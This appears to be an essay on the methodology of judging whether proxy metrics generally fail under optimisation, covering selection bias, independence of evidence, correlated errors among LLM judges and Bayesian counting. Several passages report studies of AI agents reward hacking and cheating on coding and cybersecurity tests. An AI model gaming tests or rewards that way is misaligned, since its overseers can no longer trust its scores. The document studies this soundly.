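A list of 50 failures could come from 60 attempts or from 5,000. In the first case, a developer should expect a new proxy to fail; in the second, they should expect it to work, though checking may still be worthwhile if a failure would be serious. A longer list does little to show that failure is common, because it leaves out the number of attempts.

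Even when some successes are published, the published cases will overstate how often proxies fail if failures are more likely to be published. Suppose that 10% of proxies fail and that researchers are 20 times as likely to write up a failure as a success. For every 1,000 proxies, they might publish all 100 failures and 45 of the 900 successes. A reader of these 145 reports would conclude that 69% of proxies fail.

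Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a much larger collection of 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, taken from public posts. The organisers state that the reports are unverified. A language model labelled 217 of them, or 6%, as reward hacking. That is a share of complaints, not of all agent use. By contrast, according to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined a set of real coding conversations and found flagrant or highly consequential cheating in nearly 2% of them. Researchers can compare that figure with a later one if both samples cover similar users and work.

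A headline that every model cheated has a similar weakness. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. This shows that the problem is not confined to one developer. But a model that cheats in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of cheating at least once in 300 attempts, so whether a model ever cheated depends heavily on how many attempts the testers ran.

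Researchers can also select failures unintentionally, by studying the systems in which failures are easiest to produce. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspected that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another, so they focused on OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which do so more readily. This is a sensible way to study how hacking develops, and the group reported the difficulty openly. If it had published only the later experiments, readers would not know about the models in which hacking was harder to produce.

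Cases where the proxy held are also subject to selection. Recht and colleagues chose ImageNet and CIFAR-10 partly because they were prominent and well documented. A benchmark that stopped tracking progress after a year would probably never have become prominent, so a survey of long-lived proxies will make proxies look more durable than they are.

### A fair sample of domains

A fair sample would start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as every AI benchmark introduced at a major conference in a given year. Researchers would draw from the list at random, perhaps taking a fixed number each from language, vision, medicine, recommendation and other areas so that coding agents did not dominate. The list would need to include proxies that people have since abandoned. Karwowski and colleagues' figure of 19.3% has a proper denominator, but it consists of small artificial worlds.

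The researchers would register the proxy, the target measure, the optimiser and the range of optimisation pressure for each domain before looking at outcomes, so that they could not pick a convenient target or stopping point afterwards. They would also state how large a fall in the target measure, or how long a plateau, would count as divergence. They would then publish every outcome, including those where the proxy and the target rose together.

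Registration is practical even for large studies, as Vaid showed by registering 17 experiments involving 20,111 agents in advance. All 17 concern cheating by agents, so registration protected the analysis of a known kind of failure but did not address how to choose domains.

They would also have to decide what counts as one attempt. A company might use the same engagement score in ten countries, or revise it every month. Counting each country or revision separately could multiply the successes or failures without adding much information, so the registration has to include the rule for counting attempts.

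Domains where the target can't be measured are a harder problem, because people often use a proxy precisely when the target is difficult to measure. Dropping these domains would bias the sample towards cases where failures are easy to notice and correct. Suppose researchers draw 50 domains, can measure the target in 30, and find divergence in 6 of those. The failure rate of 20% applies to the whole sample only if the other 20 domains diverge at the same rate. If none of the 20 diverged, the rate across all 50 would be 12%, and if all of them did, it would be 52%.

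## When two domains count as independent evidence

Two failures count as separate evidence for a general hypothesis only if they share the structure specified in the hypothesis and differ in everything else that could produce the same result. Even a fair sample of 50 domains would overstate the evidence if 30 of them used the same language model, because the shared model could explain the failures in those 30.

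One hypothesis is that a proxy fails when measured and unmeasured qualities compete for limited resources. Only cases with that competition can test the hypothesis, so a judge that overrates certain vocabulary is not evidence for or against it. Two cases that have the competition should differ in their models, data, scorers and target measures, because any of these might cause a failure without the competition.

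Two results are independent evidence for a hypothesis if, once we assume that the hypothesis is true, or that it is false, learning one result does not change the probability of the other. Independent results can still tend to agree, since two good tests of a true hypothesis will usually both support it. Suppose each of two results has a 90% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If the results are independent, both occur 81% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 9% of the time if it is false, so together they favour the hypothesis by 9 to 1. Now suppose that, when the hypothesis is false, a shared flaw produces either both results or neither. Both then occur 30% of the time when it is false, and the ratio falls to 2.7 (81% to 30%), slightly less than the 3 that a single result provides. The connection to look for between two domains is therefore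 a flaw that could produce both results even if the hypothesis is false.

### One origin, many descendants

Anthropologists met this problem in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs in 350 cultures. Tylor thought the patterns showed that societies pass through the same stages as they become more complex. Francis Galton's objection, now known as Galton's problem, was that cultures can also resemble each other because they borrowed a custom or inherited it from a common ancestor. Unless researchers rule out both possibilities, the customs may have developed separately in far fewer than 350 cultures.

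Biologists have the same difficulty when they compare species. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that most standard statistical methods assume independent data points, but species are not independent because they belong to a branching family tree. Researchers who ignore the tree will overstate the significance of their results. Suppose 20 species in one family all have two traits and 20 species in another family have neither. If the species were independent, the second trait would match the first by chance in all 40 species only about once in 138 billion times. But if each trait arose once, in the ancestor of one of the two families, there was an even chance that both traits would arise in the same family.

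Methods that use the family tree can still give misleading results. All of the thousands of living mammal species produce milk and have three small bones in each middle ear, but they inherited both traits from common ancestors, so they do not provide thousands of tests of whether one trait favours the other. In 2015 the biologists Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed that common tests often give a significant result in such cases, even when a single change deep in the past explains the link. Simulations in *The Community Coevolution Model with Application to the Study of Evolutionary Relationships* produced a milder version of the problem, in which a single origin gave a significant result but the same number of matches scattered across the tree tended to give a stronger one. Boyko and Beaulieu argue in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters* that a richer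 set of statistical models, which allow for hidden influences on evolution, may solve the problem.

The chatbots that picked up OpenAI's goblin habit from earlier models' outputs are a small AI example of cases that are not independent. Because they inherited the habit, they should not each count as another failure of a reward model.

### What AI domains can share

Domains can inherit a common cause through their models and data, or borrow one when researchers reuse each other's judges, measures and expectations.

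| Common element | How it could produce the same result twice | A change that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A habit from early training appears in both domains | Repeat one study with another developer's model, or in a domain without language models |
| Training data | Both systems have seen the same solutions, or learned from the same human preferences | Use newly written tasks or newly collected preferences |
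| Model judge | The judge overrates the same features in both domains | Replace it in one domain with people or a test that runs the output |
| Target measure | One flaw makes the target seem to fall in both domains | Add a second measure of a different kind |
| Researchers' expectations | Both teams choose systems known to fail, or stop once they see a failure | Fix the system and stopping point in advance |

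Many of the coding experiments described earlier used Qwen models, so ten more such experiments would add less evidence than one with a different kind of model. Researchers' shared expectations are harder to change than the choice of model. Goodhart's law is famous, and a researcher who already believes it may choose a reward that looks easy to exploit. EleutherAI's team reported moving to models in which hacking was easier to produce. The cases where proxies held up may not be fully independent either, since the ImageNet and Kaggle studies have authors in common.

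A shared element makes two experiments less independent only if it could have caused the result. For example, using the same programming language does not make them less independent if the language has no effect on whether the target falls.

### How alike language models' errors are

Using models from different companies may not make two studies independent, because the models may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

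Part of the excess arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met might choose the same one. But shared origins also seem to contribute. On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6, with other features held constant. On Helm, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. Different company names are therefore weak evidence of different origins.

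More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for developer and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so Goel and colleagues used a measure that removes this effect:

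similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them if their errors were unrelated. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity score is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every answer. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that stage. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

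When models make similar errors, using one to judge another can bias the marks. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, and the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models and found an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking. Much of that correlation reflects real differences in accuracy, but with accuracy held constant it still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

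More judges help less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a comparable result in another subject. There, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%.

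A panel of evaluators can also look more trustworthy than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging their scores still cuts random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, so the panel's verdict is much steadier than a single evaluator's but almost as biased.

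Choosing judges from different families reduces the correlation between their errors, but the benefit may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to judge whether a claim was true from models' internal activity. For one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A fall in correlation of this size should have only a modest effect. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% when the correlation is 0.36, 8.2% when it is 0.26 and 4% when their errors are unrelated. Halving each judge's error rate would reduce the share that both accept much more than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26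 does.

The judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge added two points to long answers, the scores would look the same as if long answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in general and conclude that detecting such an error takes outside information or further assumptions. One outside measure is not enough, because random noise in it looks like a shared error. Two outside measures with unrelated errors can separate noise from shared error. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different kinds of measure, such as an exact test and a judge from outside the panel.

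All this evidence concerns wrong answers and judgements, so it does not show that two models respond alike when training rewards them for exploiting a test. Thaman found that exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% among models given the same tasks, so models with similar knowledge can behave very differently. The case against treating two model judges as independent target measures is much stronger than the case against treating two models as independent subjects.

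### Whether varied evidence always counts for more

Scientists generally assume that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than repeated evidence of one kind. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis and test it with Bayesian models, which calculate how much each report should change the probability of a hypothesis. In these models, whether the thesis holds depends on how an unreliable source behaves.

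Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first major challenge in 2002. In the simplest version of their model, a reliable instrument always reports the truth and an unreliable one reports at random. Two matching reports from one instrument then suggest that it is reliable, and this can support the hypothesis more than a report from a second instrument would. Suppose an instrument has a 30% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reports in favour of the hypothesis 20% of the time. Two favourable reports from one instrument have probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.328 if the hypothesis is true and 0.028 if it is false, a ratio of 11.7. With one favourable report from each of two instruments, the ratio is 9.9.

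François Claveau objected in 2013 that an unreliable source is often more like a stuck gauge, which gives the same report every time, whatever the truth. If an unreliable instrument has a 20% chance of being stuck on a favourable report, reading it once or twice gives a ratio of 3.1, while two instruments still give 9.9. In this model, two fully independent sources are always better than one. This model is usually the better one for AI studies, because a judge that overrates long answers will do so in every experiment, and repeating the experiment cannot show that the judge is reliable.

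In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes allow reliable sources to make mistakes and biased ones to respond partly to the truth, as a medical study sponsored by a drug company might. Varied evidence can be weaker than repeated evidence here too, but only under narrow conditions. Suppose a sound study detects a true effect 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time, while a biased study always detects a true effect. Repeating the same kind of study is better than varying it only if the biased study reports a false effect less than 6.25% of the time. Below that rate, the supposedly biased study is more informative than the sound one.

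Independence also comes in degrees. Two teams may use different equipment but rely on the same mistaken assumption. Claveau found that making sources gradually more independent could weaken the support for a hypothesis, but only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, attributes these cases to Claveau's measure of partial independence, which Landes argues is inconsistent. The cases disappear under Landes's simpler measure. That measure does not remove the failures that Bovens and Hartmann found, because those come from comparing one source with two and involve no partial independence.

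### Separate sources and separate consequences

In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier distinguish two ways evidence can vary, a distinction that matters for comparing AI domains. Evidence can come from independent sources, which have no common reason to be wrong. It can also concern independent consequences of the hypothesis, meaning different things the hypothesis predicts.

Suppose we hypothesise that one mechanism makes learned proxies diverge from their targets under strong optimisation. Divergence in a particular domain is then a consequence of the hypothesis, and the method used to detect it, including the target measure and the team, is the source of evidence. Two teams that study reward models with different target measures provide separate sources for the same consequence. When one team uses the same judge on both chatbots and coding agents, it tests two consequences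 but provides only one source.

The model needs four probabilities:

- p = 0.9 is the chance that a domain diverges if the hypothesis is true.
- q = 0.3 is the chance that it diverges if the hypothesis is false, for some local reason.
- r = 0.7 is the chance that a method is reliable, in which case it reports divergence exactly when divergence occurs.
- α = 0.5 is the chance that an unreliable method always reports divergence. Otherwise it never does.

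A method is therefore biased towards divergence with probability b = (1 − r)α = 0.15. The table shows how strongly two reports of divergence support the hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the two reports if the hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if it is false. (Claveau and Grenier use the inverse.) The last column assumes the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.20.

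| Evidence | Formula | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain, one method | (pr + b) / (qr + b) | 2.2 | 0.35 |
| One domain, two methods | [p(r² + 2rb) + b²] / [q(r² + 2rb) + b²] | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| Two domains, one method | (p²r + b) / (q²r + b) | 3.4 | 0.46 |
| Two domains, two methods | [(pr + b) / (qr + b)]² | 4.7 | 0.54 |

With one method and two domains, we get both reports if the method is reliable and both domains diverge, or if the method is biased. The probability of getting both reports is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.15 = 0.717 if the hypothesis is true and 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.213 if it is false, a ratio of 3.4. The top row equals the ratio for a single report because a second report from the same method about the same domain adds nothing in this model.

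With these numbers, adding a domain helps more than adding a method, but the order can reverse when the methods are less likely to be reliable. If the chance that a method is reliable falls from 0.7 to 0.3, two methods in one domain give 1.8 and one method in two domains gives 1.6.

A second domain can even weaken the case for the hypothesis. Suppose p = 0.4, q = 0.1, r = 0.3 and α = 0.9, so the hypothesis predicts divergence in fewer than half of domains and unreliable methods nearly always report it. With one shared method, the likelihood ratio is 1.14 after a report from one domain but 1.07 after reports from two. Two real divergences would be unusual even if the hypothesis were true, so the second report is mainly evidence that the method finds divergence everywhere. If the hypothesis again starts with a probability of 0.20, the first report raises the chance that the method is biased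 from 63% to 93%, and the second raises it to 98%.

Using a separate method for the second domain raises the ratio from 1.07 to 1.29, which recovers most of the loss. Claveau and Grenier prove that replacing one fully shared source with two fully independent ones always strengthens the support, whether the reports concern one consequence or two. Testing two consequences instead of one can weaken the support only when p is less than 1 − q. In their calculations, it did so for 28% of parameter combinations with a shared source and 18% with independent sources. These percentages are not the probability of meeting such a case in practice, because the combinations are not equally likely. They conclude that the thesis is a useful rule of thumb with many exceptions.

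The unfavourable example is plausible for proxy failures. Many proxies work for years, so even a correct theory might predict divergence in only a minority of domains, and studies that set out to find failures may be prone to report them. A researcher who has found divergence in one domain should therefore use a different method when looking for it in another.

The model also assumes that nothing apart from the hypothesis makes both domains diverge. Claveau and Grenier point out that unusual warmth in the Canadian Prairies and in Eastern Europe could both result from climate change or from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. Two AI domains can likewise share a cause if they use the same base model. If that model's tendency to look for shortcuts causes failures in both coding and web research, the two divergences would be weak evidence about proxies in general, even if they are real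 and the methods are separate and reliable.

### How the AI cases compare

The target measures for learned reward models and coding tests are quite different: a larger scorer for reward models and hidden tests for code. But both domains involve language models, often from the same families. A failure in one is therefore some evidence of a failure in the other, but it would be stronger evidence if the coding results also held for programs that search for code without a language model.

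Reward models and molecule generators have less in common. They differ in data, subject and kind of output, and neither result depends on how a chatbot tends to behave. Both have the structure that the extremal account requires, which is a learned scorer and a search that can move outside the scorer's training data. Their main similarity is a weakness in the target measure, which in both cases is another learned model.

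In Gao and colleagues' experiment, errors common to the gold model and the proxies would hide some of the decline, so they cannot explain why the gold score fell. In the molecule experiment, the classifiers' earlier disagreement could exaggerate the gap. These flaws bias the results in opposite directions, so they are a poor explanation for why both studies found divergence. Together, the studies are still only evidence that the target stops improving, because the molecule scores levelled off and did not clearly fall.

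Facebook's ranking experiments have less in common with the other two cases than those cases have with each other. Their target measure is what people did over months, and no model judged the result. On independence of sources alone, they would be the best case to pair with either of the others. But they may be evidence for a different hypothesis, since nobody measured whether activity fell because the ranking had moved into unfamiliar conditions, because publishers had learned to produce clickbait, or because short-term clicks displaced something users valued more.

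## How many domains make a pattern

The apparent divergence in reward models, molecule generators and Facebook's feeds may be enough evidence for one claim and far too little for another. People who describe proxy failure as a general pattern may mean any of these:

- Failures share a tendency. Some common cause makes divergence more likely across domains, even if most proxies hold.
- Most optimised proxies fail at the pressures developers use.
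- All optimised proxies fail.

Evidence for a shared tendency comes from comparing cases with and without the supposed cause, because failures should be more common, or arrive sooner, where it is present. To show that most proxies fail, researchers need a failure rate, so they have to count successes too. They can't prove that all proxies fail by collecting failures, but one clear success refutes that claim if they have specified how much optimization pressure is enough to cause failure. If they claim only that proxies fail eventually, a proxy that has held so far is no evidence against the claim.

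### Counting independent failures

Suppose proxy metrics fail in 80% of domains if there is a general pattern and in 40% if failures have only local causes, and that the initial odds of a general pattern are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Each independent failure is twice as likely if the pattern is real, so it doubles the odds. Six failures raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, so passing 95% takes a seventh, which raises them to 32 to 1, or 97%.

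Many more failures are needed if researchers would probably find one in each domain whether or not the pattern is real. If a determined search finds a failure in 96% of domains when the pattern is real and in 80% when it is not, each failure multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and it takes 24 failures to raise the probability that the pattern is real above 95%. Even a simple search can have a similar effect. With the original rates, researchers who try three unrelated systems in each domain and report any that fails will find a failure 99% of the time if the pattern is real and 78% of the time if it is not, so they would need 19 failures to pass 95%.

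The chance that a proxy clearly holds is 20% if the pattern is real and 60% if it is not, so finding one that holds divides the odds that the pattern is real by three. If the proxy holds despite the determined search, the probabilities are 4% and 20%, and the odds are divided by five. It would take nine more failures from the same kind of search to restore the odds. When researchers try hard to break proxies, a proxy that holds is therefore much more informative than one that fails.

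Seven failures in a row would also be slightly odd, because even if the pattern is real, such a run happens only about one time in five. Twelve failures in 15 domains would be more typical, and would raise the probability that the pattern is real to 97%. A researcher who reports an unbroken run should expect readers to ask about cases where the proxy held.

Proxies can have a real tendency to fail even if most of them work. Suppose that proxies fail in 30% of domains if there is a shared cause and in 10% if there is not. Six failures in 20 domains would then raise the probability of a shared cause from 20% to 84%.

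### Allowing for dependence

All these sums assume independent failures. The formula that Kohli used for judges can correct for dependence, by replacing the number of domains, n, with an effective number:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between the results of two domains. The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing two people in one household usually reveals less than interviewing two strangers. Ten domains with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. For ten domains to be worth seven, the correlation would have to be below 0.05.

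Other studies of judges found correlations similar to or higher than Kohli's. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, estimates that 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations among 13 judges of 0.49 on two benchmarks with human labels and 0.71 on a third with labels from GPT-4. The higher correlation lowers the ceiling on independent votes from about 2.0 to 1.4. Correlation also makes agreement among judges less reliable. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

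The effective number is an approximation, and it depends on what is measured. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of models with people on three sets of language tasks. The panel was worth about 2 independent votes when judged by whether the models made errors on the same items. It was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when judged by how closely its spread of answers matched people's, and 4.2 to 6.5 when judged by the variety of its errors.

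The formula is exact for the random error in an average, but not for the probability of a hypothesis. If we treat ten failures with a correlation of 0.3 as 2.7 independent ones, the pattern in the example reaches a probability of 62%. An explicit model of the dependence gives 72% for the same ten failures. It assumes that the failure rate for the whole collection of domains varies around 80% or 40%, following a beta distribution wide enough to produce the same correlation. The probability has no ceiling in this model, but passing 95% takes more than 90 failures in a row, compared with seven if the failures are independent.

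The formula's result also depends on which correlation is used. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates it separately for correct and incorrect items, because an accurate judge's repeated verdicts agree simply by being right. Likewise, the relevant correlation between domains is the one that remains once we assume that the pattern is real, or that it is not. One result per domain is too little to estimate this correlation, so researchers would have to study several systems in each domain or state the value they assume.

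### What an unbroken run shows

One can also estimate the failure rate directly, without comparing two hypotheses. If a fraction f of all domains diverge, n domains drawn at random will all diverge with probability fⁿ. Setting fⁿ to 5% and solving for f gives the lowest failure rate compatible with all n diverging, at 95% confidence.

| Failures in an unbroken run | Failure rate, with 95% confidence |
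|---|---|
| 3 | At least 37% |
| 5 | At least 55% |
| 7 | At least 65% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

If proxies fail in all of five randomly chosen domains, that is enough to support the claim that most proxies fail. If the true failure rate were below 65%, seven failures in seven domains would happen less than 5% of the time. One exception makes higher rates much harder to establish, because supporting a rate of 95% then takes 92 failures in 93 domains.

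Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* describes simulations of accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. With 59 runs, engineers can be 95% confident that the highest result is above at least 95% of possible results. According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, the method is popular because it is simple and suits regulators. The paper also examines how the method's assumptions affect the results.

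Random sampling is the assumption that matters most for AI. Engineers can draw a simulation's inputs at random from ranges they specify, but the well-known proxy failures are not a random sample, so we could not estimate the failure rate from even 59 of them.

### Allowing domains to differ

A single failure rate also hides differences in how badly proxies fail. A hierarchical model gives each domain its own effect, treats those effects as draws from a wider population, and estimates the average effect and the spread between domains.

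Suppose researchers apply a similar increase in pressure in ten randomly chosen domains and measure the change in the target precisely, on a comparable scale. The average change is −0.30 standard deviations, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across domains. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −0.48 to −0.12, so the target falls on average. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the next domain's result should lie, runs from −0.89 to +0.29, so a developer with a new proxy could quite plausibly see the target improve.

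Studying more domains would eventually let us estimate the average almost exactly, but the prediction interval would never become narrower than about −0.79 to +0.19, because the domains themselves differ. With only three domains and the same average and spread, the interval would run from −1.54 to +0.94, which is almost useless to the developer.

The model can also have several levels, with chatbots and coding agents inside a larger group of language-model domains. Ten more coding studies would then improve the estimate for coding but add little information about molecule generators. But two or three large groups are too few to estimate reliably how much such groups differ.

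### Ruling out rivals

Counting domains may be the wrong approach. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that varied evidence works by ruling out alternative explanations, and that a new case can do this without being independent of the earlier ones.

Schupbach's main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant moving in water. He suspected that their unusual size and shape caused the motion, but pollen from other plants moved in the same way. Powdered minerals did too, which ruled out a life force as the cause. Later physicists varied the container, the liquid and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin concluded that the motion came from within the liquid, as Einstein's molecular explanation implied.

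These experiments were far from independent. Two kinds of pollen in the same water share most of the conditions that could mislead an observer. Testing the second kind was still valuable because its grains had a different shape, and the shape of the first plant's pollen was still a plausible explanation for the result.

On this account, a new result supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis makes the result almost certain and a surviving rival makes it almost impossible. The more plausible the rival was, the more support the hypothesis gains. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 30%, a known rival 50%, and explanations nobody has thought of 20%. A result that rules out the rival but fits the other explanations raises the hypothesis to 60%. If the rival had started at 5% and the unknown explanations at 65%, the same result would raise the hypothesis to 32%. A repeat experiment that fits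 all the explanations leaves the hypothesis at 30%.

Counting cases and eliminating alternative explanations are compatible, because both depend on how probable a result is under each explanation. Counting works well for ruling out separate local causes, since a long run of coincidences is improbable. It works badly when one shared cause, such as a common base model, could produce the whole run.

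Elimination is also limited by unknown explanations. In the example, if they fit every result as well as the hypothesis does, ruling out more known rivals can never raise the hypothesis above 60%. Rivals can also be true together. Schupbach counts two explanations as competitors if accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain, even when they are compatible. But a coding agent may have both an incomplete test and a habit of looking for shortcuts. A failure in a molecule generator shows that failure can happen without the habit, but the habit may still contribute to failures in coding.

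Schupbach extends the account to theoretical models. The philosopher Margherita Harris disputes this extension in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025). Suppose several models of an epidemic all predict that a treatment will eradicate the disease. The treatment's real effect can explain these predictions only if we also assume that the models are adequate for detecting that effect, which is part of what is in doubt. The same objection applies to simulated proxy failures. Grid worlds and five-output examples can show that a mechanism is possible under many assumptions, but their agreement does not rule out other explanations for a failure in a real system.

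The idea that a new kind of case has special value is much older. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell used the word "consilience" for a hypothesis that explains facts of a different kind from those that inspired it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* gives Newton's law of gravity as Whewell's model case. Newton inferred the same attractive force from moons, planets and falling bodies, and could extend the law to the tides without adding new assumptions. By contrast, supporters of phlogiston, a substance once thought to explain burning, had to give it negative weight to fit the facts about weight.

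Whewell's test is harder to pass than it may seem. Strathern's sentence about measures and targets fits new domains easily because it makes no precise prediction about any of them. Yano and colleagues' formula for the turning point in best-of-n is a better candidate. If it predicted when a molecule search would start to fail, using only the classifier's measured errors and no new adjustments, that would be much stronger evidence than another example of a misleading score.

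John Stuart Mill objected that a second hypothesis might explain all the same facts, just as someone could write an inscription with two meanings. Whewell answered partly from history, claiming that no false theory had ever achieved consilience. Coko (2023) points out in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century* that Whewell's own best examples, Newton's gravity and the wave theory of light, are not strictly true by today's standards. Consilience therefore doesn't guarantee truth. But Newton's law still predicts most orbits very well, and a similarly good approximation would be enough for a developer deciding when to stop optimising. Schupbach's approach answers Mill more directly, because it involves looking for cases where the competing explanations make different predictions.

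### Counting the reported cases

By a generous count, proxy metrics fail in six domains: reward models, coding tests, tuned prompts, leaderboards, molecule generators and social media feeds. The count is generous because the evidence on prompts and leaderboards consists mostly of single gaps between proxy and target. The health-care, X-ray, chip and weather cases are not evidence for or against the pattern, since no one tested in them whether the target fell behind the proxy as optimization pressure grew.

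The first four domains share language models, training methods and often judges, so a stricter count treats them as one. Proxies held in the ImageNet and Kaggle studies, which also count as one case because they share authors and a method. The table uses the earlier rates and starting odds.

| Way of counting | Failures | Proxies that held | Probability of a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each failing domain separately | 6 | Ignored | 94% |
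| Language-model domains as one | 3 | Ignored | 67% |
| The same, including test sets | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| The same, if a search would have found most failures anyway | 3 | 1 | 13% |

None of these percentages estimates the real probability, because the rates and starting odds are invented. The comparison still shows that the same evidence can give anything from 13% to 94%, depending on decisions that authors often leave unstated. Treating the four language-model domains as a single case is also a harsh assumption. With a correlation of 0.3, they would count as about two independent cases, which would raise the 40% to about 59%.

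ImageNet is a counterexample to the claim that all proxies fail, if the target is accuracy on new images of the same kind and the pressure is a decade of competition. The claim that most proxies fail remains unproven. Even if the three groups of failures were random draws, they would support only a failure rate of at least 37%, and adding the test sets as a fourth draw lowers that bound to about 25%.

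There is better evidence for a shared tendency, but it has to be a specific one. One example is the extremal hypothesis, which holds that learned scorers become unreliable as optimisation moves outputs away from the scorers' training data. The evidence for rival hypotheses is different.

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it | Why it survives, if it does |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model was faulty | Gao and colleagues found the decline with reward models of many sizes | It does not survive as an explanation of their results |
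| The gold model misjudged the answers | Later experiments found a rise and fall with GPT-4 as the judge | GPT-4 is a language model too, and may share some errors |
| Only language models behave this way | Scores from the control classifiers levelled off in molecule searches | The classifiers disagreed before the search began |
| Model-based target measures create the decline | Activity fell in Facebook's two-year experiment, which used no model as a judge | The cause of that fall may have been something other than extremal error |
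| Researchers chose systems that were likely to fail | None of these cases | Nobody drew the domains at random |

This table omits coding tests because they are not learned scorers. The lost compiler is good evidence for the broader claim that optimisation finds shortcuts, but it cannot be used to test a hypothesis about a scorer's training data.

Another coding experiment with a Qwen model would add to the count without ruling out any of the remaining rival explanations. A molecule search could rule some out. Researchers would start with classifiers that agree well on existing molecules, optimise against one of them, and test molecules from successive stages in a laboratory. If real activity fell while the score kept rising, the result could not be due to the use of language models, a model-based measure of the target, or earlier disagreement between the classifiers. If activity rose with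 the score, the extremal hypothesis would lose much of its support outside language models.

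## How evaluation can keep up with optimisation

Developers need ways to catch proxy failures in time, even though no one has settled how often proxies fail. An evaluation keeps up with optimisation if people find and repair its errors before the harm from exploiting them outweighs the real gains. An evaluation with known flaws can therefore still keep up.

Suppose each round of training improves a model's outputs by 2 points on average. In the first round, 1% of outputs also use an exploit that makes them 50 points worse, and this share doubles each round. After four rounds, the model has gained 8 points from real learning and lost 4 to the exploit. After six, it has gained 12 and lost 16. A developer can therefore keep up by checking for the exploit and removing it every three rounds, but not every six.

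Frequent checks have a cost of their own, because a developer who acts on test results gradually fits the system to the test.

### How much reuse a test set can bear

The error from reusing a test set depends on whether the queries are adaptive, meaning that each one depends on the answers to earlier ones. Suppose a developer scores k models on the same n questions. If the developer chose all the models beforehand, the largest error among the k scores is of the order of √(log k / n). If each model can depend on earlier scores, the worst case is of the order of √(k / n). With 10,000 questions and 1,000 models, the formulas give about 3 and 30 percentage points.

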